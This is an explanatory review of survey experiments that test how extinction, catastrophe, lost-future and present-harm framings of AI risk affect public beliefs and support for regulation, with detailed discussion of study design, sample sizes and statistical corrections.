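# Experiments comparing extinction, catastrophe and long-term-future messages about AI risk

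## The messages being compared and how a message test works

People who want governments to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe its dangers in different ways. Some warn that AI could kill everyone alive. Others describe a disaster that many people would survive, the loss of all future generations, or more everyday harms such as unemployment. Advocacy groups, research nonprofits and academics have tested these descriptions on members of the public, mostly in online surveys and occasionally in focus groups, to learn which ones people believe, which ones worry people, and whether any increase support for regulation.

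Most of these experiments compare messages about extinction with messages about AI's present harms. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read either that AI would kill everyone alive or that it would deprive humanity of its future. The evidence on that comparison is indirect and comes mainly from studies of how people think about human extinction from any cause, so it deserves less weight than a direct test would.

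### Four framings

A framing is a choice about which side of a subject to present to an audience. An extinction framing is a warning that AI could kill everyone alive. A catastrophe framing is a warning about a very large AI disaster that need not kill everyone. A long-term-potential framing is a warning that an AI disaster would deprive humanity of its future, including all later generations. Advocates disputed the value of this last theme for public messages in 2022. Researchers usually test these framings against a present-harm framing, which is about things people already see or expect soon, such as job loss or harm to children.

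Extinction and lost potential are separate reasons for alarm, even though the death of every human also ends the human future. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) distinguishes them with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Anyone who mainly counts deaths will see the bigger loss between no catastrophe and 80%, while anyone who mainly cares about the future will see it between 80% and 100%, because survivors could rebuild. An audience that counts deaths should therefore find a catastrophe message almost as alarming as an extinction message, and a sentence about future generations would add little.

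Either loss can also happen without the other in the real world. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists cases in which humanity survives but loses most of what it could have become. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilization never returning, or an oppressive regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the planet. Humans might also disappear but leave successors, possibly artificial ones, with the intelligence and capacity for feeling that made humans matter. Greaves argues that this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, though most members of the public would probably take little comfort from that.

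### An extinction statement, and the trouble with "existential"

The best-known extinction message is one sentence from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (May 30, 2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The signers included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

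The CAIS statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so anyone asked to agree or disagree has to judge both whether AI could cause extinction and whether the problem belongs beside those threats. It gives no probability, date or account of how AI would cause extinction, and it doesn't mention later generations. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 36% of the dissenters asked for their reasons said that other priorities mattered more, with many pointing to the threats named in the statement, while 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Some of the people who objected to the comparison might still want action on AI, so a poll on the statement measures reactions to the comparison as well as to the warning.

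Everybody understands the word "extinction", but "existential risk" is harder, and its definitions vary. In his 2002 essay *Existential risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the term to outcomes that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", so either extinction or the loss of long-term potential qualifies. Toby Ord's 2020 definition, discussed in the essay *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, is based on the destruction of long-term potential and treats extinction as one way that can happen. The U.S. Code (2022) defines existential risk only as the potential for human extinction, and uses a separate term, global catastrophic risk, for events that could seriously set back civilization worldwide. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) conceded that "existential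 risk" is jargon and advised people to say "extinction risk" wherever that would do.

The same blurring occurs in survey questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked an audience at Harvard how probable it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who answers 70% may be imagining a world without people, or one where people survive but have no say in what happens. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) use "existential risk" for a story in which AI escapes human control, with potentially catastrophic consequences, which is closer to a catastrophe framing. Two studies can therefore both use the label "existential risk" but test different messages.

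Listeners also fill in what a message leaves out. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that most participants pictured human extinction as a catastrophic event, full of suffering, that killed all living humans. Yet participants rated the loss of all human progress and the duty to protect future generations among the strongest reasons why extinction would be bad, along with the pain of the people dying. People who hear only about deaths may therefore think of the lost future themselves, which would shrink the gap between the two framings.

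### A matched pair

A fair test of two framings needs messages that differ in the framing and in as little else as possible. Here is an invented pair, with an arbitrary probability. The everyone-dies version:

> A panel of AI researchers sees a 5% chance that an advanced AI system will escape human control by 2075 and cause human extinction. Every person alive on that day, in every country, would die.

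The lost-future version:

> A panel of AI researchers estimates a 5% chance that an advanced AI system will escape human control by 2075 and cause human extinction. Humanity would lose its future, including every generation still to come.

The two versions give the same event, probability, deadline and source, and their closing sentences are both eleven words long. If readers are randomly assigned to a version, a reliable difference in their answers must come from the closing sentence.

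Both versions deliberately include the phrase "cause human extinction". Without it, readers of the lost-future version could imagine a permanent dictatorship, and the two groups would be reacting to different events. But because both groups read the word "extinction", the pair tests a difference of emphasis. A researcher who wanted to know how people respond to a speech about humanity's potential on its own would have to match the two versions less closely.

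Unintended differences between the two messages can easily spoil the comparison. If the lost-future version gives a 30% risk and the everyone-dies version gives 5%, any extra worry might be a response to the number. If the everyone-dies version describes a mother searching for her child, the experiment becomes partly a test of storytelling. Writers can add such details without noticing, because a death is easier to picture than a generation that never exists. If one message is longer, it may give people more reasons and hold their attention for longer, or it may bore them into quitting, and either would muddy the result. Naming a famous scientist in only one message would do the same.

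The closest existing model is a study by Schubert and colleagues on extinction in general. One group judged the three outcomes from Parfit's thought experiment. Another judged the same outcomes after reading that humanity could go on to a long future unless it went extinct. A further group read that this future would be better than today in every conceivable way. This last text changes both how much people think about the future and how good they expect it to be. The researchers could separate the two effects only because they had also tested the reminder about a long future on its own.

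Studies of AI messages have used rougher controls. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that every group read similar prose. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, kept their messages as similar in length as they could. A single line about an AI therapist lowered the average for all their mental health messages, which is a good reason to write several versions of each framing. Such care probably matters more here than on most subjects. In the Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019), researchers concluded that lay views on how bad extinction would be may be rather unstable, and that minor changes of wording may have especially large effects on them.

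### Four kinds of study

A message test is a study that shows people different messages and compares their responses. The strongest kind is a randomized experiment, in which a computer randomly assigns each participant to a message or to a control group that sees no message or an unrelated one, as a baseline. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics and prior worry, so a difference in their answers comes from either the message or chance. Researchers use statistics to estimate roughly how large a difference chance alone could produce.

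Hoes and Gilardi ran three such experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each treatment group read five headlines with short lead texts about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, and the control group read none. This design can show that a set of five headlines changed the average answer, but not which headline caused the change. The control group also had no reason to think about AI before the questions, so part of any effect could come from simply having the subject in mind. Comparing the existential-risk group directly with the immediate-risk group avoids this second problem, because both groups read about AI.

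In a pre-post study, researchers question the same people before and after a message, often with no control group. In *Paper Summary*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, describes using this design to test Americans and Dutch people, with everyone getting the same message. Researchers can see which individuals changed their answers, but people can change their answers for reasons other than the message.

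At the Harvard event, Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes and then answered questions and counterarguments. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 filled in both surveys. Their median estimate of the risk moved up one 20-point bracket, from 40–60% to 60–80%, but the mean rose by only about 6 points, and 61% gave the same answer both times. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to attend and may have felt some pressure to report more alarm after the talk. A second group, randomly assigned to hear an unrelated lecture, would have shown how much of the 6-point rise was due to the arguments.

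MaxDiff measures how messages rank against one another. People see a few messages at a time and pick the most and the least compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues gave 1,063 Americans 15 of these choices each, with four messages per choice drawn at random from a pool of 18. Forced choices stop people from rating everything highly, and they let a researcher sort many messages efficiently. But the scores are relative, so they don't show whether the top message persuades anyone or whether the bottom one works better than no message. Participants are also predicting which message would get them to act, and people don't always predict this well.

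In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script. The readings show which parts of the script, sometimes which phrases, the audience responds to well or badly, and the discussion afterwards may give some idea why. Dial tests are a tool for drafting, since the groups are small and the script tends to change as the researchers learn. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the researchers made two changes for the second round. They added a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had the script admit that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Participants began to mention *Terminator* and *2001*. Engagious suspects that the admission may have prompted this, but the cause is uncertain because both changes were made in the same round. The firm's more important conclusion, that a real example of harm made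 catastrophic risks plausible, is uncertain for the same reason.

### What counts as a response

Which message works best depends on the effect being measured. A message can change how probable a person thinks the disaster is (perceived likelihood), how worried they are, and how much they support a policy. It can also seem more or less credible, and it can lead to action, such as signing a petition or calling a representative. Researchers often measure one or two of these effects and then write as if the others followed.

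In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in the early summer of 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The second figure measures salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. A message could double the share of voters who think extinction is likely without changing the share who name AI as a top issue.

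Coleman and colleagues produced a gap of this sort in an experiment. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be this century to deserve the highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million, which lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%. By their own stated standards, more people then had reason to put extinction first. Yet their preferences barely changed when they weighed it against healthcare, education and other present concerns.

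A poorly designed question can also combine outcomes that should be measured separately. In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how likely they thought it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each harm. They suspected that the answers mixed likelihood with impact, and later asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. They also distinguished supporting a petition from signing it, a difference that may matter a lot in politics.

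### How many people a comparison needs

Researchers often report the size of a difference as d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. They usually call a d of 0.2 small. In the city experiment, participants marked their priorities on a scale from −3 to +3. The averages were 0.54 without the warm-up and 0.64 with it, and the standard deviation was about 1.5, so d was 0.07. Even with a thousand people, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from just below zero to about 0.2, so the experiment is evidence against a large effect but doesn't rule out a small one.

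For yes-or-no answers the arithmetic is just as sobering. Suppose 400 people read the everyone-dies version and 400 read the lost-future version, and support for regulation comes out at 62% and 58%. The standard error, the typical size of a chance error in that gap, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points.

The 95% interval, a range built to contain the true gap in 95 of 100 repeated studies, extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. Here that is 4 points plus or minus 7, so the everyone-dies version might be anywhere from 3 points worse to 11 points better. This result doesn't establish that it is the better message.

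How many people would settle it? Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. For a true gap of 4 points at these levels of support, the number needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.42) / 0.04² ≈ 2,350.

With 400 people per group, the chance of detecting the real difference is only about one in five. Studies that did detect it would exaggerate it, because at that size a gap must reach about 7 points, nearly twice the real difference, to count as a detection. Two groups of 2,350 come to 4,700 people, which is a lot for a campaign's budget, though Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 for their third experiment alone and divided them among four groups.

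Comparing a message with no message usually takes fewer people than comparing two messages. Suppose support is 50% among people who read nothing. The everyone-dies version then raises support by 12 points, which about 265 people per group would be enough to detect. The lost-future version raises it by 8 points, which takes about 605 per group. The two messages differ by only 4 points, and because the required number grows with the inverse square of the gap, detecting half the gap takes about four times as many people. A study with 400 people per group can therefore find that both messages work but be unable to determine which works better.

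The extra participants are needed only if the two messages have similar effects. If the lost-future version lowered support to 44%, the messages would differ by 18 percentage points, and about 120 people per group would be enough.

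## What extinction headlines do to beliefs about AI risk

People who read a few headlines about AI escaping human control become slightly more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their concern about bias, misinformation and job loss doesn't seem to fall much, though critics of such headlines have feared it would. Most of the evidence for both findings comes from three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, and the second finding is less certain than their paper's title suggests.

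### Three experiments and a troublesome question

The researchers ran the first experiment on February 1, 2024, with 3,000 Americans. The second followed on May 21, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on June 13, with 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, balanced the samples for gender and ideology, and let nobody take part twice. They preregistered all three experiments, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance so that readers could tell if they later built the paper around the most favorable result.

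The existential-risk group read five headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk. According to the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024), Gilardi and four co-authors use "existential risk narrative" for warnings that future AI could escape human control, with potentially catastrophic outcomes. That definition covers both extinction and disasters that many people would survive. The design also does not isolate the loss of future generations, because even if one headline had mentioned humanity's descendants, its effect could not be separated from the effects of the other four.

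In the first experiment, participants rated AI's capability to cause various harms on a scale from 1 to 5. Because the question combined causing a harm with being capable of causing it, two people with identical beliefs could give opposite answers. Someone who is sure that AI could wipe out humanity, and equally sure that governments will prevent it, might answer 5 if they took the question to be about what AI is capable of, or 1 if they took it to be about what AI will cause. Hoes and Gilardi revised the question because of a separate problem, which was that it mixed likelihood and impact.

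The second experiment used separate questions about likelihood within ten years and about impact, each on a scale from 1 to 10. The third experiment included all three measures, with capability on both a 5-point and a 10-point scale. Its participants also rated every statement about existential harms, immediate harms and benefits, whereas earlier participants had rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

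In the third experiment, participants rated existential harms lower than immediate harms for both capability and likelihood. This is unsurprising, since biased software and deepfakes already exist, and the ten-year limit excludes a catastrophe that someone expects in 2060. It is odder that participants rated the impact of existential harms about the same as that of immediate harms and of AI's benefits. Perhaps many people gave high scores to everything, or took "significant" to mean something other than "bad". Either way, the question seems poorly suited to measuring how much worse people think a catastrophe for humanity would be than, for example, a wave of job losses.

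The main questions were about capability, likelihood and impact, not worry, and a person can think a harm is more likely without worrying about it more. But in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, which reported the results to the public, Gilardi says that respondents are "much more worried about present risks" than about potential future catastrophes. The claim may well be true, and it fits the MaxDiff ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which existential risk came lowest among the themes.

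### Small changes in belief

For the existential-risk headlines, the table gives the effects that the researchers report in the text of their article. A positive number means the headlines raised the average rating. The adjusted P-values account for the number of hypotheses.

| Belief | Scale | Experiment | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing existential harm | 1–5 | First | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
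| | 1–5 | Third | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI is capable of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms would have a significant impact | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
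| | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A rise of 0.28 on the 5-point scale is equivalent to 28 of every 100 people moving up one step while the rest stay where they were. That is 7% of the scale's range. The 0.31 on the 10-point scale is a smaller change relative to its range, about 3%, because that scale has nine steps instead of four.

All three figures for existential harm are for capability, a measure the researchers had come to distrust. The article's text gives no corresponding estimates for likelihood or impact. Someone who reads the headlines may come away more impressed by what AI could do without thinking a catastrophe any more probable in the next decade. The data therefore don't support a claim as broad as "Extinction headlines raise concern about extinction."

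### Why a P-value of 0.04 wasn't enough

A P-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant. If they test effects that don't exist, this rule gives them a false alarm about once in every 20 tests, and Hoes and Gilardi had many tests. They preregistered 18 hypotheses for the first experiment, 27 for the second and 24 for the third. If the headlines had done nothing at all in the third experiment, and the 24 tests were independent of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm would have been

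1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71.

The bluntest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each P-value by the number of tests. With 24 tests, 0.04 would become 0.96. This protects well against false alarms but also misses many real effects. A less strict method, developed by the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, aims to limit the share of false alarms among the results that researchers call significant. It essentially multiplies each P-value by the number of tests divided by the value's rank, counting from the smallest. If 0.04 were the fourth smallest of 24 values, it would become 0.04 × 24/4 = 0.24. The article doesn't name the correction it used, but its adjusted values look much more like results of the second method than the first.

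The rise of 0.31, with an adjusted P of 0.25, is weak evidence of an effect by itself. But the 5-point version of the question, in the same experiment, showed a rise that stayed significant after the correction, and the first experiment had found a very similar one. Most likely, the headlines have a real but small effect on perceived capability, and the 10-point scale happened to measure it badly.

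### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

The researchers designed the experiments to test the distraction hypothesis, the idea that talk of extinction reduces concern about the harms AI is already causing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes a broader version, the Distraction Argument, in which a focus on hypothetical catastrophes diverts resources as well as attention. Some critics also allege a motive, such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who regards the existential story as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

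Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* warned in 2023 that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and AI researchers from more pressing risks such as mass surveillance and disinformation. An online experiment can test whether it distracts the public. If people have a limited supply of concern, those who read about catastrophe should rate present harms as less likely or less significant than the control group does.

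In the first experiment, the existential-risk headlines instead raised AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, and the effect remained statistically significant after correction. A frightening story may make AI seem more powerful in general, and therefore more capable of everyday damage. In the third experiment, the rise was smaller, at 0.12 points, and was not significant after correction.

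The second experiment produced the best evidence for distraction. Participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the 10-point scale. The adjusted P-value was 0.051, but missing the usual 0.05 threshold by 0.001 is not a good reason to dismiss the result. The effect is also plausible, because a biased hiring program may seem minor beside a story about humanity losing control of AI. The same group rated immediate harms as 0.36 points more likely, although that result was much weaker after correction. Taken at face value, the two changes would mean that people expected more everyday harm but thought it less important.

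Neither change appeared in the larger third experiment, where perceived impact rose by 0.11 and perceived likelihood by 0.07, both well within the range of chance. The experiment could still have missed a small fall. The estimates and their P-values imply 95% intervals of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for impact and −0.2 to +0.3 for likelihood, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale would be hard to reconcile with these results.

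The disagreement between the two experiments is harder to explain. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between −0.42 and +0.11 only about once in a hundred tries, but that makes the gap look more unusual than it is, because it was picked out afterwards as the most striking disagreement. Nationality could matter, since half of the participants in the second experiment were British and none in the third were. The change in the questionnaire could also matter. In the third experiment everyone, including the control group, worked through the whole list of existential harms. If thinking about catastrophe makes job loss seem minor, the list may have had some of that effect on the control group too, which would have shrunk the difference between the groups.

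These results are fairly good evidence against a large distraction effect on individuals, and weaker evidence against a small one. The paper's title claims that existential-risk narratives "do not distract", which is stronger than the finding in its results section that there is no consistent evidence that they do. Hoes's comment in the University of Zurich release is also closer to the data than the title is. She says that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" take attention away from current ones.

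A comparison with the control group also can't detect one kind of distraction. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may leave out one about biased software, and its readers then miss what the second story would have taught them, even if the first doesn't lower their concern. A researcher would estimate that loss by comparing the existential-risk group with the immediate-risk group. The experiments also measured responses to five headlines in one sitting in 2024, whereas critics are mostly talking about years of coverage. What the public believes before seeing such headlines may have changed since then too, given that 27% of voters in Jain's 2026 poll thought extinction from AI likely.

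Whether extinction warnings distract institutions is a separate question from whether they distract individuals. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that companies turned attention to future risks while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes. AlgorithmWatch says this made present risks seem smaller and let the companies claim that only they could control what they had built. Ordinary people's ratings of AI harms provide almost no evidence about whether that happened. A test would need records of what legislators debated, what they dropped from bills and who lobbied them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open the effects on institutional agendas,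 funding and regulatory attention.

### A full article, and a single sentence

An American experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 used a longer message and found larger effects. In May 2024, 3,165 people read either a 426-word mock news article about AI's benefits, a 405-word article about its risks, or, in the control group, only a short definition of AI. The risk article lowered expectations by an average of 0.80 points on a 7-point scale combining jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, while the benefits article raised them by 0.40. The risk article also lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised the importance people attached to federal regulation by 0.21. The benefits article did not make people consider regulation less important.

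The risk article provides little evidence about extinction warnings in particular, because it combined many dangers. It covered the same subjects as the benefits article, including work, medicine and education, and its themes ranged from serious errors and personal surveillance to the harm that unfeeling robots might do. The study's abstract also lists both job loss and "uncontrolled superintelligent machines" as risks of AI. The passages on everyday harms could have produced the whole effect, and the robots might even have weakened it by making the article less believable. The design can't test either possibility, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of any single theme.

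Two other features of the study probably inflate the larger effects. Participants read about work, medicine and education and then answered questions about jobs, health care and education, so some may have been repeating what they had just read. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This filter didn't apply to the control group, which had no article to read, and that may partly explain why it had 1,330 people while the other groups had 829 and 877. If the filter removed mainly bored or impatient people, the groups were no longer fully comparable.

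The shortest warning came from *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 experiment in a nationally representative American survey. Its one-sentence "Pandora's box" message said that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read it, 58% among those who read no message and 59% among those who read that AI could improve lives. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. The message warned explicitly of extinction but also mentioned disrupted lives, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the extinction warning.

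Longer messages appeared to have larger effects across the three studies. The single sentence lowered support by 3 percentage points, the five headlines changed perceived capability by 6 or 7% of the 5-point scale, and the full article changed expectations by 13% of the scale used to measure them. But the messages also differed in content, and the researchers measured different things, so length is only one possible explanation.

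### Everyone, or most people

None of these experiments can show whether "AI could kill everyone" alarms people more than "AI could kill most people". Testing this would require two messages about AI that differ only in the severity of the outcome, and no published experiment appears to have compared such messages.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, varied the cause and deadline in its question about extinction but not the severity of the outcome. Each participant answered one of three versions, which asked about future AI advances in general, humans being unable to control advanced AI, or AI advances within the next 100 years. All three combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. The general version, which Kestin and Soares adapted for their Harvard audience, drew a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

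The city experiment by Coleman and colleagues comes a little closer, since half of the participants considered the death of a million people before the death of everyone. But all participants judged extinction, and the smaller disaster served to make it stand out. The researchers also listed AI as just one of several possible causes, along with nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. They suggest that future work compare extinction with catastrophes that fall short of it.

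A 2019 study by Schubert and colleagues comes closest to testing severity. It used Parfit's three outcomes (no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone) without naming a cause. In the plain version, 257 British participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst, and the 213 who put them in the expected order then judged which difference was greater. Only 50 of them (23%) saw a bigger difference between 80% and 100% dying than between no catastrophe and 80% dying. The share was 19% in an American sample and 37% among students at Oxford.

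The death of the last fifth of humanity, then, is not what makes extinction terrible to most people. If they think about AI the same way, a campaign would lose little by using whichever warning is more believable.

The answers don't quite establish that, because participants said only which step was bigger, not by how much. Suppose someone rates no catastrophe at 0, the death of 80% of humanity at 51 and extinction at 100. The first step is 51 points and the second is 49, so this person is in the majority but considers extinction almost twice as bad as the death of 80%. Someone else in the majority might rate the two catastrophes at 95 and 100. These two people would probably respond quite differently to a pair of messages about AI catastrophe and AI extinction. The death of 80% of humanity is also an extreme catastrophe. Extinction could seem worse by a much wider margin when compared with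 an AI disaster that kills ten million people.

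## Messages about future generations and humanity's long-term potential

In *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) advised people who warn the public about AI to say less about the distant future. He was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the best ways to help others. Many of them had begun to present their work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war as "longtermism", which the philosopher William MacAskill defines as the view that people should do much more to protect the interests of future generations. MacAskill replied in the comments. They disagreed partly about how strangers respond to each message, and MacAskill had some data on that question.

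### "You and everyone you know"

Alexander started from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. On that timeline, a reader under 50 might well be alive when a misaligned AI killed everyone. Campaigners who warn listeners that AI could kill them can give them a reason to be afraid without first winning an ethical argument about the moral worth of people in the year 30,000. They are also less open to the complaint that they neglect people who are suffering now. Objections will then mostly be about whether the danger is real, which is the question most worth debating.

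Alexander thought campaigners would lose little by this, because people who care about the far future and people who care only about the present nearly always favor the same projects. To make them disagree, he had to invent a choice between certainly lifting a billion people out of poverty and taking a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is equivalent to saving 100 million people alive today, and only concern for the unborn gives a reason to prefer preventing the war. He pointed out that real donors almost never face such a choice.

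In part of his reply, MacAskill warned against armchair reasoning. He wrote that small changes of wording can produce very different reactions, and gave the example of "We care about future generations" and "We care about the unborn". People who have spent years with an idea also find it hard to imagine hearing it for the first time.

His other argument was that the reason a message gives people can affect what they do once persuaded. Campaigners who tell people to eat less meat for their health may lead them to replace beef with chicken, which takes more animals to produce the same amount of meat. Similarly, someone who learns about AI without caring about future generations might accept a small risk of death for a chance at digital immortality, and want AI sooner. That person would also have little reason to worry about a future in which humanity survives but AI locks in bad values.

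A commenter replied to MacAskill that anyone who works on AI risk has to accept the arguments about AI anyway, so starting with longtermism only adds another claim to accept. This seems right for a short public message. MacAskill's worry about motives applies better to people choosing a career than to voters deciding whether to support a law, though a campaign that expects its supporters to stay for decades might take it seriously.

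### Unpublished tests and published pilots

MacAskill's data came from message tests by the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities. By his account, longtermism and existential risk got similarly good reactions from the educated general public. Of the three messages that did best, one used the COVID-19 pandemic to argue for preparing for threats to humanity's long-term future, another warned that "your children or grandchildren" would probably face some disaster, and the third was about ensuring a good future for our children's children and their children. Only the third does not mention danger, so the results support messages about risk at least as much as messages about the future.

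Rethink Priorities also compared names for the danger. "Global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did a fair amount better than "existential risk", the term Alexander preferred.

None of the messages was specifically about AI. In the closest item, respondents said how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks. AI ranked last, though MacAskill didn't think this revealed much. The answers also predate ChatGPT.

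Rethink Priorities seems never to have published these results. In a funding proposal on Manifund, *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, it lists the tests MacAskill discussed as examples of its past work and explains that more than 80% of its projects were private commissions, many of which it cannot share. Without sample sizes, scores or the full list of messages, outsiders can't tell whether the winning messages beat the others by a wide margin or by chance. MacAskill was also promoting a book about longtermism at the time, though he reported the poor showing of "existential risk" as well as the results that favored his views.

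In November 2024, Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies. In one, about 1,400 Americans rated short descriptions of causes, and a computer chose which of two wordings of each cause they saw. The milder wording for AI was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation", while the bolder one mentioned threats that "could threaten the extinction of humanity". Bolder wordings were generally less popular across the eight causes, but for pandemics, mentioning humanity's destruction made no apparent difference. Only the milder AI wording offers research and regulation as a remedy, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the word "extinction".

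Another pilot tested labels on about 2,100 Americans, who saw a set of names, a set of descriptions, or both together. "Longtermism" did poorly in all three groups and was the item participants most often chose as their least liked. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well throughout. In the British pilot, about 1,200 people rated names and descriptions together on a 7-point scale. AI safety scored 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95 and longtermism 4.75. Rethink Priorities estimates that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism.

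These results look worse for longtermism than the ones MacAskill reported, but the wording may explain the difference. The American pilot described longtermism as "positively influencing the long-term future, potentially hundreds or thousands of years away" and named no threat, while its description of global catastrophic risk reduction named several, including pandemics and nuclear war. People may want to protect their great-grandchildren without liking an ideology about the next few thousand years. Rethink Priorities warns that a longtermist argument could do well even though the label does badly. The British participants' rating of 4.75 was above the midpoint of the scale, so they mildly liked longtermism, though they liked everything else on the list more.

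The pilots also support MacAskill's distrust of judging messages without testing them. Rethink Priorities set up questions on Manifold, a prediction market, about six of the comparisons, and the forecasters got four wrong. For instance, they gave "effective giving" a 72% chance of beating AI safety with the British public, but it lost.

### What a reminder of the future does

The best evidence that thinking about the future changes how people judge extinction comes from experiments by Schubert and colleagues based on Parfit's three outcomes. They count people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if the step from 80% to 100% dying seems worse to them than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. To find out why this view is rare, they randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to the plain version or one of four variations.

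In the zebra version, the catastrophes killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. In the sterilization version, nobody died, but 80% or 100% of people could no longer have children. The reminder version added a note to the plain version about the long-term consequences, including the chance that survivors would recover. In the utopia version, unless everyone died, humanity went on to live for a very long time without war, crime or depression.

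The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans and ran the plain and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – |
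| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The zebra and sterilization results suggest that human deaths distract people from thinking about the future. When a catastrophe kills no people, more participants notice that a species reduced to a fifth of its numbers can recover, while an extinct one can't. The American sterilization result is weaker evidence than the others because a rise from 19% to 29% in groups of that size could plausibly be due to chance.

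The reminder matters most for anyone writing a message about AI. It was only a few sentences long, but it raised the share by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States. Part of that rise may reflect obedience, because participants read an instruction to "please remember to consider" the long-term consequences, with the key words in bold, and then answered a question to which those consequences were obviously relevant.

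The share of participants who passed the filter for the final question varied among the versions, so the groups in the table are no longer strictly random. But even if everyone who failed it is counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the share of British participants who do still rises from 19% to 39% with the reminder, and to 67% with the utopia.

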